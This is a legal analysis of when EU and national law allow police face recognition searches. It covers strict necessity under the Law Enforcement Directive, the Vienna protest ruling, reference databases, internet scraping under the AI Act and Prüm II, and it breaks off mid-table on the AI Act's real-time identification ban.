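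The law forbids the software to use biometric identification, process biometric data or recognise faces. It also forbids automatic links with other personal data files, and an alert alone cannot justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. The list of events the software may detect limits police as much as the ban on biometrics does. Wearing a red jacket is not a listed event, so officers could not use the software to follow a man by his jacket, even though searching for the jacket is not biometric.

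The choice of definition matters for fall detection. Software that detects people on the ground may analyse their posture, which recital 15 of the AI Act lists as a human feature, so posture data could be biometric under the Act. Such data are not biometric under the data protection definition, which applied when France passed the law, if the software cannot single anyone out. Applying the AI Act's definition to the French law would prohibit a function that the decree expressly allows.

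The experiment was due to end on 31 March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it to 2027 in a law on transport security, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had too little connection with the original bill. The government then included an extension to 31 December 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

A wider security law, known as RIPOST, also includes algorithmic video surveillance among its main measures, according to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, which opposes the law. Parliament adopted it in July 2026. On 14 August the Constitutional Council upheld most of it but struck down several provisions, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). For footage analysed after 31 March 2025, a French force cannot rely on the 2023 law's original authorisation alone and must point to a later provision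 that was in force on the day it used the software.

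## Deciding whether national law permits the search

When a search uses biometric data to identify someone, the Law Enforcement Directive sets four tests. A law must cover the search, and the search must be strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. The police must not leave a decision that harms someone to software alone. They must also have assessed the risks before they began using the system. A search that fails any one of these tests is unlawful. In the Vienna protest case, the data protection authority accepted that no milder method would have identified the man, but ruled against the police because the law contained no safeguards.

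### A law that covers the search

Article 8 requires a law that names at least the objectives, data and purposes of the processing. This need not be an act of parliament. Under Recital 33, other kinds of legal rule are enough if the national constitution allows them, but they must be clear and precise, and people must be able to foresee how police will apply them.

Article 10 adds that the law must authorise the use of biometric data, unless the use protects someone's vital interests or the person has "manifestly made public" the data. Police can't easily rely on the second exception for a face search, because the European Data Protection Board considers that someone who publishes a photograph has not published a biometric template of their face.

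An official should start with the exact provision the police cite and check whether it covers comparison by software. A power to keep photographs does not necessarily include a power to search them automatically. Section 98c of the German Code of Criminal Procedure allows automated comparison of data from a criminal case with other stored police data, but it does not mention faces. According to a 2025 paper by the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, police may so far compare pictures of wanted people only with the police's own databases. The section's general wording therefore limits which databases police may search but sets few rules for how they search them.

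### What strict necessity means

The Court of Justice explained strict necessity in two rulings about V.S., a Bulgarian woman accused of belonging to a group that committed tax fraud. Police wanted to photograph her and take her fingerprints and a DNA sample for their records. When she refused, they asked a criminal court to let them do it by force. Bulgarian law provided for such records on everyone accused of an intentional offence that the state prosecutes, and the criminal court had no power to check whether there were serious grounds for the accusation.

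In C-205/21, decided on 26 January 2023, the Court of Justice accepted that a criminal court could authorise police to collect an accused person's biometric and genetic data by force without checking whether there were serious grounds to believe the person had committed the offence, provided that another court could review the accusation later. But it held that Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive rules out collecting these data systematically from everyone accused of an intentional offence. Police must verify, and be able to demonstrate, that collecting the data is strictly necessary for a specific objective and that a less intrusive measure would not achieve it. An accusation alone does not show this, because intentional offences range from minor to very serious.

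The Court also listed circumstances police may have to weigh, including the nature and gravity of the alleged offence, how it happened, any link with other proceedings, and the person's criminal record or individual profile.

The case then went to the Sofia City Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether it could make the necessity assessment itself when police applied to take the data by force. In C-80/23, decided on 28 November 2024, the Court of Justice answered that it could not and that the police have to make the assessment. That is sensible in practice, since only the cases of people who refuse would reach a judge.

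Both rulings concern collecting data for a police file. A force could argue that they do not apply to searching the file, but Article 10 covers all processing, and the Directive's definition of processing includes consulting and using data. A face search also compares the probe image with the templates of everyone on file, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with the case. Applied to a face search, the rulings mean that a force should be able to produce:

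- the specific aim of the search, such as identifying the person who used a stolen card at a named shop (an aim like "fighting crime" is too general);
- the other ways of identifying the person that officers tried or considered, and why these would not have worked;
- an explanation of why the offence is serious enough, given its circumstances, to justify using biometric data;
- evidence that the police made this assessment themselves before they ran the search.

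The usual conditions in Austria and Germany fall short of the Directive's test. Austria limits searches to intentional offences, which is almost as broad as the Bulgarian category. Karner told parliament that the face must also be the only lead, but that rule addresses less intrusive means and not the seriousness of the offence. Section 98c of the German Code of Criminal Procedure does not require a serious offence either. German police can still meet the Directive's test, but they have to apply it in each case in addition to the code.

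According to *Kritik an Gesichtserkennung bei Demo-Teilnehmenden* (Rochel, 2026), an officer in the German city of Ulm who was investigating Palestine activists allegedly also used face recognition to identify uninvolved people at a demonstration. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights group that brings test cases, considers this unlawful and accuses the police of investigating without any concrete lead. If the allegation is true, the searches would fail both section 98c and the strict necessity requirement, because the people identified were not suspected of anything.

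### Decisions by software alone

Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National law can permit such decisions only with safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Decisions that use biometric data must also be subject to suitable measures to protect the person's rights and legitimate interests.

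Most police face searches avoid this prohibition because a specialist reviews the candidates and an investigator decides what to do. It is less clear whether that is enough when they simply follow the score. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision under the GDPR when it calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan, if a lender draws strongly on that probability.

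A defence lawyer could apply the same reasoning to a match score that prosecutors treat as near-certain, as the Graz prosecutors reportedly did before David P. was wrongfully detained. The police would reply that a match only starts an inquiry, whereas a low credit score can end a loan application. That reply is good where an examiner really rejects candidates and detectives look for independent evidence, but weak where nobody can show what the human review added.

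### Assessment and consultation before use

Article 27 requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, particularly when it uses new technology. The assessment must describe the processing, the risks, and the measures the force will take against them. A force that writes it after years of searches, as French police did with BriefCam, does so too late to use it in choosing a system.

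Under Article 28, police must consult the data protection authority before processing data that will form part of a new filing system if the assessment shows a high risk that the force has not reduced, or if the type of processing is itself high-risk. If the authority expects an infringement, it has up to six weeks to give written advice and can extend this by a month. Governments must also consult the authority when they prepare laws on police data.

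The words "new filing system" leave a gap in the duty to consult. The Vienna police described their face recognition software as a subsystem of the existing identification file. A force could argue on that basis that it created no new filing system and did not have to consult anyone. Article 27 is not limited to new filing systems, so police must still carry out an impact assessment when they add face recognition to an existing file.

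### The Vienna protest search

The Austrian data protection authority published its decision of 22 July 2026 in pseudonymised form, available from the legal database JUSLINE (2026). The man, whom News.at calls N., took part in a demonstration against the European Gas Conference on 27 March 2023. Police arrested about 140 people around the conference. They arrested N. on suspicion of resisting state authority and serious joint violence, and photographed his face because he would not identify himself.

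On 5 April, officers compared the photograph with the central identification file using FaceVACS-DBScan, a program from the German company Cognitec. The results listed a picture of N. first, with a score of 91.15%. Police then treated him as a suspect, questioned him on 6 June and took his photograph and identification data again. The Vienna public prosecutor's office dropped the case on 8 February 2024. Authorities also dropped the cases against the other activists, 165 in all.

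N. learned of the face search on 19 April 2024, when the police answered his request for access to his data. Austria's Data Protection Act gives people one year to complain after learning of an event, and three years at most after the event itself. N. filed his complaint on 18 April 2025, shortly before the one-year limit expired.

The authority examined only the automated comparison, because his complaint did not challenge the photograph taken at the protest or the storage of his older picture.

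#### Why section 75 was not enough

The police relied on section 75(2) of the Security Police Act, which empowers the security authorities to "process" the data in the central identification file. The authority did not dispute that this is a law, but held that it could not support a face search. Section 39 of the Data Protection Act, which implements Article 10 of the Directive in Austrian law, requires effective measures to protect people's rights, but section 75(2) contains no conditions for automated comparison, no special limits on access, no procedural guarantees and no restriction on using biometric data.

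The police replied that section 75 already ties the processing to conditions and purposes. The authority found those conditions in section 75(1), which deals with storing data in the file, and section 75(2) does not repeat them. Another paragraph allows police to compare traces collected under the Code of Criminal Procedure, but the authority did not consider the photographs to be such traces, and that paragraph has no safeguards either.

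The police also said they had taken their own procedural and organisational measures, but did not describe them. The authority held that internal measures could not meet the requirement anyway, relying on the official explanatory notes to section 39, under which the measures must be set out in legislation.

The police based their most interesting argument on the history of section 75(2). The provision used to let them "use and compare" the data, and the explanatory notes to that version covered automated comparison of photographs. Parliament replaced the phrase with "process" in the 2018 reform that adapted Austrian law to the new EU data protection rules. The police took the old notes as evidence that parliament had wanted face recognition. The authority replied that notes are not law, and that a legislature wanting to regulate such comparisons would have kept the word "compare" or made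 it more precise. The first point is convincing. The second is less convincing, because "processing" is the standard term in the EU rules for every use of data, and parliament may have changed the wording only to match it.

On strict necessity, the authority largely agreed with the police that milder means would not have identified N. It accepted this in one sentence, did not discuss how serious the alleged offences were, and did not cite C-205/21 or C-80/23. A court hearing an appeal could examine strict necessity more closely and might find a further reason to rule against the police.

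epicenter.works wrote that the authority had followed the argument in its complaint on every point, including that Article 11 requires safeguards in law. In fact the decision rests on Article 10 and does not deal with automated decisions. This matters for other cases, because police can often defeat an objection under Article 11 by pointing to a human examiner, but a human examiner does not supply the safeguards missing from a statute.

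#### What follows for searches since 2020

The formal ruling covers one search on one day. It declares that the police violated N.'s right to secrecy but does not order them to stop using the software. The reasoning also applies to every other search under section 75, because the section contained no safeguards for those either. epicenter.works concludes that all automated face matching since 2020 that relied only on this law was unlawful, and it wants the practice to end.

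Few of the people affected will be able to use the ruling. The three-year limit appears to bar new complaints about almost every search that police ran before the end of 2023. Most of those people probably never asked for their data and so never learned of the search. The decision also leaves open whether criminal courts may still use evidence that police found through such a match.

After the authority's decision, the police had four weeks to appeal to the Federal Administrative Court, and the interior ministry announced that it would contest the decision. By early December 2026, there was no public report of a judgment or of an amendment to section 75. If the court upholds the decision, Austria will need new legislation to continue the searches. The authority listed possible safeguards, drawing on a 2017 opinion of the Article 29 Working Party, the European Data Protection Board's predecessor.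 These include limiting searches to certain offences, requiring approval from a court or another independent body, restricting staff access and prohibiting police from passing the data on.

### Different outcomes in Hamburg and France

The Vienna decision was the opposite of two earlier rulings, in which courts sided with the state.

| Case | Decision under review | Rule the state relied on | Result |
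|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, 2019 | Regulator's order to delete face templates | General clause on sensitive data | Court annulled the order |
| France, 2022 | Refusal to repeal the TAJ face recognition rule | Decree that mentions face recognition | Court upheld the rule |
| Vienna, 2026 | One search of the central file | General power to process identification data | Authority found a violation |

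After the riots at the 2017 G20 summit, Hamburg police collected video and photographs from their own cameras, public transport, the media and members of the public. Software made templates of the faces so that investigators could search all the material for a suspect. The city's data protection commissioner, Johannes Caspar, ordered the police to delete the templates in December 2018. He objected that the collection covered large numbers of people who were not suspected of anything, and that no specific law allowed it.

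Hamburg's administrative court annulled the order in October 2019. It held that the police could rely on section 48 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which allows processing of sensitive data where strictly necessary. The court found that Caspar had objected to the lack of a more specific law but had not shown that the way the police actually used the data broke the existing one. Section 48 requires safeguards but gives only examples, such as access limits and encryption, and leaves the choice to the police. Caspar sought to appeal, but the police deleted the templates in May 2020 because they no longer needed them for their investigations.

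In France, La Quadrature du Net asked the government to repeal the provision that allows face recognition in the TAJ, the national file of criminal case histories. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, rejected the group's challenge on 26 April 2022. The court reasoned that because the file covers millions of people, officers could not compare a picture with all of them by hand as reliably as a properly configured algorithm could. It accepted that face recognition could be "absolutely necessary", the French term for the strict necessity test, and noted that police may use it only when someone's identity is in doubt.

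The argument about size is partly circular. The more people a state puts in its file, the more it needs software to search the file, so on this reasoning a larger file makes face recognition easier to justify. The court's restriction to cases of real doubt is a better safeguard, but it works only if officers check each time whether face recognition is needed.

The legal texts explain part of the difference. The French rule is public and mentions face recognition, whereas the Austrian law mentions only processing. The German clause is also general, but the Hamburg court accepted that police could choose the safeguards, while the Austrian authority required legislation to set them. The institutions also had different tasks. Caspar had to justify an order that destroyed evidence in open investigations, and the Council of State reviewed a rule in the abstract. The Austrian authority only had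 to decide whether one completed search had been lawful.

The Hamburg and French rulings predate C-205/21, and neither court had to ask whether police assess and document strict necessity in each case. A lawyer who cites either ruling today should expect this objection, though it does not make the French decree unlawful. The Hamburg ruling is the weaker precedent, because section 48 contains little more on face recognition than the Directive itself.

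### Two scenarios from the European Data Protection Board

The European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 05/2022 on face recognition in law enforcement, final since April 2023, apply the Directive to fictional cases. They are not binding, but national authorities adopted them jointly and are likely to follow them.

In one scenario, police want to identify children who may have been abducted. Under a law written for this purpose, only specially authorised staff may compare such a child's face with a database of missing children. The Board considers that this can be lawful because the aim is precise, the harm is grave, and the database contains only people whom police are trying to find and protect.

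Another scenario closely resembles Hamburg. After riots at a demonstration, police gather footage from many sources, make templates of everyone in it and search them for suspects, relying on general powers of criminal procedure. The Board finds that this fails the tests of necessity and proportionality. Most people in the footage merely happened to be there, and fear of ending up in such a collection may keep others away from protests. N. described the same effect to the Austrian news agency APA, in a report published by News.at. He said he always has to expect sudden prosecution if he attends such a demonstration.

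Many ordinary searches fall between the two. Searching a file of convicted people for a robber has a precise aim, like searching for an abducted child, but it exposes many people who have nothing to do with the robbery to a false match. The Vienna search involved a protest, but police compared only one arrested man's picture. Under the Board's approach, this search would be easier to defend than Hamburg's collection if Austria had a suitable law.

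### Whether general powers and internal rules are enough

Police forces have a serious argument for relying on general powers. Legislators can't rewrite the law for every new program, and police have long compared fingerprints under provisions that do not describe the software. Internal rules can be more detailed than a statute, and a ministry can tighten them quickly after a mistake. Austria's rules are in some respects stricter than Germany's code. The Directive does not require an act of parliament.

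The wording of Article 10 leaves some room for this view because it requires "appropriate safeguards" but does not specify where they must be set out. The English text of recital 37 is ambiguous on this point. It refers to safeguards for the rights and freedoms of the data subject "laid down by law", which could mean that either the safeguards or the rights must be in law. In the German text, which the Austrian authority cited, the phrase applies to the rights. The authority's view that the safeguards must be in legislation therefore depends heavily on the Austrian explanatory notes, and the ministry could argue on appeal that EU law does not require this.

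In November 2025, in a case about Czech police records (C-57/23), the Court of Justice accepted that national case law can fill in the details of a general provision on collecting and storing biometric data, as long as people can find that case law and foresee its effect.

That ruling still requires a general rule that sets minimum conditions, and case law that people can consult, so it helps police less than it seems to. Unpublished instructions meet neither requirement. A ministry can change them overnight, a suspect can't invoke them, and a court can't easily tell whether officers followed them. In Vienna, the police did not describe their measures to the authority reviewing them.

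Merely repeating Article 10 in national law does not solve the problem either. In its guidelines, the Board rejects this as too vague to authorise face recognition, which directly contradicts the reasoning in Hamburg. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), requiring detailed rules on the scope and use of such measures and strong safeguards against abuse. The case concerned a man whom Moscow police identified by face recognition after he had protested peacefully and alone in the metro.

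The police argument therefore fails when a broad power is backed only by internal instructions. It is much stronger when a short statute is combined with a published, binding regulation that lists the offences, the databases, who approves a search and who may see the results. Such a regulation could be updated without a new act of parliament, if the national constitution allows it. In Austria, as the authority interprets the law, parliament would still have to put the main safeguards in the statute.

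## Judging which faces may be in the reference database

Police can have the legal power to run a face search and still search pictures they should no longer hold. In the Vienna protest case, the data protection authority never examined whether N.'s older photograph belonged in the file. Anyone judging a search should also ask where the stored pictures came from and what reason police have for keeping them.

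### Police photographs

The Law Enforcement Directive covers a custody photograph from the day police take it until they delete it. Article 5 requires each state to set time limits, either for erasing data or for periodically reviewing whether police still need it. Article 6 requires police, as far as possible, to distinguish clearly between suspects, convicted people, victims and others such as witnesses. Under Article 16, a person can ask for erasure, and police must erase biometric data that they hold without a legal basis or without strict necessity. If they need the data as evidence, they must restrict its use instead.

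#### Taking the photograph

The V.S. rulings bar police from routinely photographing everyone accused of an intentional offence. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further on 19 March 2026 in Comdribus, a French case. Paris police detained a man in May 2020 for organising a demonstration without notice and for disobedience, and he refused to let them take identification data, according to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-371/24* (2026). He was a climate activist and had already told the police who he was, according to eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics*.

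French law makes refusing to give fingerprints or be photographed a separate offence. The Court held that police may not demand fingerprints and photographs systematically and must give clear reasons for demanding them. Without those reasons, the penalty for refusing is invalid. France can still punish a refusal when the police have justified their request, so the ruling is less sweeping than EDRi's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France’s police profiling* suggests in calling it "a scathing condemnation of France". But a defence lawyer can now ask why police took the photograph that produced a match, and a force that took photographs routinely may have no reasons on record.

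#### Keeping the photograph

In January 2024 the Court ruled on how long police may keep such data (C-118/22). A Bulgarian man, NG, was convicted of giving false testimony, served a suspended sentence and later obtained legal rehabilitation. The police refused to remove him from their register, which held fingerprints, photographs and DNA profiles of convicted people until they died. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-118/22* (2024), the Court found this incompatible with the Directive because the storage covered everyone convicted of an intentional offence and had no time limit other than death. Police must periodically review whether they still need the data, and the person must be able to have them erased when they do not.

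*JH v Policejní prezidium* (C-57/23), decided by the CJEU in November 2025, concerns a Czech public official, JH, whom police investigated for breaching his duty in managing someone else's property. In January 2016 they took his fingerprints, a cheek swab and photographs over his objections. A court gave him a suspended three-year sentence in 2017. In 2022 the Prague City Court ordered the police to delete the data, partly because Czech police law gave too little guidance on proportionality. The police appealed, and the appeal court put questions to the CJEU.

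The CJEU ruled that national law need not set a maximum storage period if it sets appropriate time limits for review. Police may also decide under internal rules whether they need to keep someone's data, according to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-57/23* (2025). Wahl (2026), in *ECJ*, summarises the ruling as allowing indiscriminate collection and indefinite storage, subject to strict necessity and regular review.

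A law may cover a broad group, such as everyone suspected of an intentional offence, but police must still show that storing each person's data is strictly necessary. Internal rules can guide that decision, but they do not replace the law that authorises the storage. The Bulgarian register failed because nobody had to reconsider an entry, whereas Czech police must check at least every three years whether they still need the data.

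A review can be a formality. To find out whether it was, an official should ask when the last review took place, what reason the police recorded for keeping the picture, and how many entries the force deleted in its last round of reviews. A force that reviews 100,000 entries and deletes none is probably not reviewing them properly.

#### People whose cases ended

Police files often keep records of people who were acquitted or never charged. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled against France twice over this. In *M.K. v. France* (2013), police kept the fingerprints of a man who had been acquitted of stealing books and had a second case against him dropped by prosecutors. In *Brunet v. France* (2014), a predecessor of the TAJ was to hold a man's details for 20 years after a domestic dispute, although the prosecutor had closed the case following mediation.

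The problem continued in the TAJ, which replaced the old file. In October 2024 CNIL reprimanded the interior and justice ministries because courts and prosecutors often did not pass on acquittals and dropped cases. Someone could therefore remain in the file as a suspect long after a court had cleared them. Reviewing a record does little good if the officer does not know how the case ended. Czech law addresses this by requiring courts and prosecutors to keep the police continuously informed of final decisions.

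Germany's Federal Constitutional Court raised a similar objection in October 2024 to the storage of suspects' data in the police information network that also supplies GES. It held that police need grounds beyond a past accusation to expect that the person will have a connection to future offences. It also held that the law must set adequate rules on how long police keep the data. The court gave legislators until the end of July 2025 to replace the provision.

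### Passport and identity card registers

EU law requires passports to carry a face image in their chip, but leaves states to decide whether police may search a register of these images. The Court of Justice said so in Willems (C-446/12) in 2015, when Dutch applicants objected that the authorities might later use their passport data for other purposes. The passport office works under the GDPR, and Article 6(4) allows a new use that is incompatible with the original purpose if the person consents or if a law provides for it and is necessary and proportionate. Police therefore need a provision that opens the register to face searches. A general duty on authorities to help each other would be a weak substitute.

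German passport law forbids a nationwide database of the biometric data in passports, which is the opposite of Hungary's solution.

The difficulty with letting police search a register is that almost nobody in it has any link to the crime. The Court of Justice relied on a similar point when it rejected the general retention of phone and internet traffic data for fighting crime. Supporters can argue that the state already holds the pictures lawfully, so a search adds only a brief comparison that most people never notice. A law limited to murder, missing children or unidentified bodies would be much easier to defend than one that lets police search the whole population for a shoplifter.

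### Asylum and border files

The EU keeps face images of many non-EU nationals in its own databases, and police can search them only under strict conditions. Eurodac, the asylum database, has operated under new rules since 12 June 2026 and collects face images and fingerprints from people aged six and over. The Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, records the faces of short-stay travellers at the external border.

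Police may query either system only in a specific case of terrorism or other serious crime, and only after checking their national databases. A separate body must verify that the police meet these conditions. These limits exist because the people in the systems gave their data to claim asylum or cross a border.

Asylum applicants' photographs can be much less protected in national databases than in Eurodac. Section 16 of Germany's Asylum Act allows the authorities to use applicants' identification data in criminal proceedings, so police can use GES to compare a shoplifter's picture with a refugee's photograph, even though shoplifting is far too minor an offence for a Eurodac search.

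The authorities can reasonably justify some of these uses. Many refugees arrive without documents, so a photograph may be the only way to identify them, including after a fatal accident. But this does not explain why police should always include refugees in searches for unknown thieves but leave out other residents who have no police record.

In 2008 the Court of Justice ruled on a comparable inequality in Huber (C-524/06), holding that Germany could not keep a special data system on resident citizens of other EU states to fight crime, because it kept no such system on Germans. The ruling rests on the equal treatment of EU citizens, so refugees cannot rely on it directly. It is more relevant to Austria's plan to connect its police system to the central register of foreign nationals, if that register includes EU citizens.

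### Images from the internet

#### The ban on untargeted scraping

Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or closed-circuit footage. Scraping means automatically copying material from many pages. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers selling such a system, putting it into service for this purpose and using it. It has no exception for police.

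Lawyers argue about the word "untargeted." The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat collection as untargeted when it does not focus on a particular person or group, so software that looks only for pictures of one named fugitive falls outside the ban.

The GDPR and the Directive cover more kinds of collection but leave more room for justification:

| Point | AI Act, Article 5(1)(e) | GDPR | Law Enforcement Directive |
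|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Suppliers and users of the AI system | Companies and other non-police bodies | Police and criminal justice bodies |
| What triggers the rule | Untargeted scraping for a face recognition database | Any processing of personal data | Any processing of personal data |
| Voice or gait | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Possible justification | None | A legal ground, plus an exception for biometric data | National law, strict necessity and safeguards |
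| Collections made earlier | No duty to delete | Erasure if unlawful | Erasure if unlawful |

A company that scraped billions of faces before 2025 and then stopped would therefore be unlikely to breach the AI Act's ban, but the GDPR could still require it to delete them. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands each fined Clearview AI between €20 million and €30.5 million under the GDPR. Collecting these fines has been difficult because Clearview has no office in the EU.

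#### Clearview in Sweden and Finland

Swedish and Finnish police both used Clearview before any law provided for it. In Sweden, officers used it several times between autumn 2019 and March 2020, some of them without authorisation. The data protection authority found that the police had processed biometric data unlawfully and had made no impact assessment. In February 2021 it fined the police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000. It also ordered them to train staff, to inform the people whose data they had sent to Clearview where secrecy rules allowed, and to do what they could to have Clearview erase the data.

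In Finland, a National Bureau of Investigation unit that works on child sexual abuse tested Clearview's service in early 2020 to identify possible victims. In September 2021, the deputy data protection ombudsman reprimanded the National Police Board and ordered the police to notify the people concerned where possible and to ask Clearview to erase their pictures. Finnish law does not allow the regulator to fine public authorities, so the milder sanction does not mean that it took the breach less seriously. The unit had a very strong reason to search, but it sent children's pictures to a foreign company without first checking whether this was lawful.

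### Germany's plans to search the internet

German police most often cite the case of Daniela Klette, a suspected former member of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group. She had lived in hiding for about three decades. In late 2023 a journalist working with a German podcast uploaded old wanted pictures to PimEyes, a public search engine for faces, and soon found recent photographs of a woman at a capoeira club in Berlin. Police arrested Klette in the city in February 2024 and said a tip from the public had led them to her. Many politicians and police officers asked why a journalist could use a tool that detectives could not.

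Later that year, after several terrorist attacks, the government of the time proposed such a power, which would have let the BKA retrospectively compare biometric data with publicly accessible data from the internet. Köver (2026) reports in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, on the news site netzpolitik.org, that the package failed in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, and that the coalition collapsed before it could try again. Another bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der polizeilichen Befugnisse*, took up the idea in the same parliamentary term but did not become law.

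#### The bills of 2026

The current German government presented new plans in April 2026, which have become three bills on criminal investigations, the BKA's work against international terrorism, and other police work. The bill on investigations, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026), would add section 98d to the Code of Criminal Procedure. The government says investigators may currently compare a suspect's picture with internet images only by hand, using ordinary search engines.

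Section 98d would allow software to compare biometric data from a criminal case with biometric data that anyone can access online. Police could use it to investigate the facts, or to identify or locate a suspect or a witness. Specific facts must point to an offence that is of substantial significance in the individual case, and other methods must be hopeless or much harder. A prosecutor must order the comparison. In an emergency, investigators may order it themselves but must obtain the prosecutor's decision within 48 hours. Comparison with live data would be unlawful.

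Police would have to record which software they used and when, which unit ran it, and enough detail to establish which data they collected. They would have to delete the data immediately afterwards unless it contains a concrete lead for this or another case. These rules are much stricter than those in section 98c, which GES searches rely on.

The bill still leaves some gaps. No judge has to approve the search. Because of the exception for leads in other cases, a search for a robber could start an investigation of somebody else. The bill adds only the person in the search picture to the list of people police must notify, so a lookalike whose photographs officers examined and rejected may never find out. The bill also refers to biometric data in general, which could include voices or the way someone walks in an online video, while the AI Act's scraping ban covers only faces.

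The Bundestag first debated the proposals on 8 July 2026 (dpa-AFX, *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei*, 2026). Campaigners collected more than 167,000 signatures against them (Baack, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*, 2026). The interior committee heard eight experts on 21 September. By early December there was no public report of a final vote, so section 98d was still a proposal and gave police no power to search.

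The terrorism bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse zur Abwehr von Gefahren*, is drafted to require the Bundesrat's consent, which the 2024 package did not get. The criminal procedure bill has no such clause. Whether a state police force may run a search also depends on that state's own police law, and some states have already created powers for remote biometric identification to prevent danger. Jennissen (2026), in *KI für alle*, describes a wave of such laws that would turn the internet into a police database.

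#### Whether police can search without a standing database

The dispute about the AI Act depends on whether software can compare a face with those on the internet without first building a database of them. Section 98d does not specify how the comparison should work.

According to Köver, Martina Link, the BKA's vice-president, told the interior committee that the open wording was an advantage because police could use outside providers such as PimEyes instead of collecting and storing the pictures themselves, which the AI Act forbids. Köver objects that the providers' own collections break the same rule, so police would avoid the infringement only by relying on the providers' infringement.

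The text of the Act gives Link's position some support. The ban concerns systems that create or expand a database, and a detective who sends one picture to a finished index does neither. But a service that keeps its index up to date is still scraping, and the ban also covers the use of such a system. Even if a court accepted the narrow reading, police would be obtaining biometric data from a collection that probably breaches the GDPR. Given the sanctions in Sweden and Finland, a regulator would probably object to that.

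Köver reports that both an expert report for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and the Bundestag's research service concluded that an internet face search is not possible without a database. A rough calculation with assumed figures shows why police would struggle to scan the web afresh for each case and delete everything afterwards. One billion pictures of 100 kilobytes each amount to 100 terabytes, which would take about 22 hours to download at 10 gigabits a second. The software would also have to find the pictures and compute a template for every face in them, then repeat this for the next suspect. One billion stored templates of two kilobytes each would fill only two terabytes, and a computer could search them in seconds.

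The bill's cost estimate does not make clear which method the government expects. One state estimated that the comparison software would cost €100,000 to €200,000 a year to run, which looks more like the price of a licence than the cost of repeatedly copying a large part of the web.

A targeted search would more clearly fall outside the ban. Police could collect pictures only from places connected with the suspect, such as relatives' accounts or a former employer's website, and compare a few thousand faces. This would help in many cases, but it probably would not have found Klette, because investigators would have had to know to look at a capoeira club. Police most want to search when they have no idea where to look, and those searches need an index of the faces of people who have nothing to do with the case.

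Among supporters of the bills, the detectives' union BDK (2026) calls the comparison indispensable to modern investigation and considers the legal framework sound. Alexander Poitz of another police union told the committee that the draft separates public data from protected private spaces and allows searches only for a specific reason. But publishing a photograph of a face does not make a template of that face public, and friends or event organisers post many pictures without asking the people in them.

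Nearly all the experts who did not represent the police wanted changes to the draft, and some wanted parliament to drop the powers altogether. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor at a federal university for public administration, said the government could not rely on constitutional case law about video surveillance or number plate scanners, and that the draft's thresholds and procedural safeguards were inadequate. Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch said the requirements to delete data would have no effect in practice, since people would have to assume that their faces and voices were in the database anyway. Her objection is strongest if police use a commercial index, because the provider would keep its collection even if police deleted their own results the same day.

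If the bills pass unchanged, a judge who reviews an internet search should ask which provider or software the police used and where its index came from. The log required by section 98d would include the name of the software, but it need not include how the provider collected the faces.

### Faces held by police in other countries

EU police compare DNA profiles and fingerprints with each other's databases under the Prüm rules, which the EU adopted in 2008. Regulation (EU) 2024/982, known as Prüm II, adds face images and entered into force in April 2024.

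Police can run a face search under Prüm II only in an individual case, and only for an offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least one year in the requesting state. They send the probe image to a central router, which eu-LISA is responsible for building. The router forwards the image to the national databases the police have selected. Each country's own system makes the comparison and returns any matching images with reference numbers but no names. The router does not hold a European collection of faces.

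A trained member of staff in the requesting country must then compare the images and confirm a match. The other country sends a basic set of personal details only after this confirmation and after the requesting police have described the facts and the suspected offence. It normally does so within 48 hours. If its law requires a judge's approval, the 48 hours start when the judge gives it.

Separating images from names protects people whom the examiner rejects, because the requesting police never learn who they are. It does not make false matches less likely. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of the German file alone would return 7.5 false candidates on average, and adding the French file would raise the average to 15.5. Scores from different countries' software may also not be comparable.

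Under Prüm II, weaknesses in one country's database can also affect people elsewhere. A Spanish investigation could lead to somebody whose photograph French police should have deleted years earlier, and the Spanish examiner would see a good likeness without knowing that the image should be gone. States must supply images from databases set up to prevent, detect or investigate crime, which should exclude ordinary passport registers. It is less clear how this rule applies to a mixed collection such as Germany's, where a police system holds asylum seekers' photographs.

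The regulation requires the European Commission to set the date for the first searches through the router in an implementing act, once the technical rules exist and eu-LISA has tested the system successfully. Until that date, police who want a face checked abroad have to ask the other country directly, and its officers may run the search only if their national law allows it.

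## Applying the AI Act to live and recorded identification

The AI Act's rules for a police biometric search depend on whether it is live or uses recorded footage. Police may run live searches in public places only for a few listed purposes, and only where a national law allows it. They may search recordings when investigating any offence, and the Act's controls on those searches do not apply yet.

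### Four questions that decide whether the ban applies

Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of a system that identifies people remotely, in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. If one of the four conditions fails, the ban does not apply, although data protection law still does. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* contain examples for each condition, including these:

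| Question | Inside the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Is it remote identification? | Cameras on the walls or ceiling of a metro station compare passengers with a list | Passengers step up to a biometric ticket gate |
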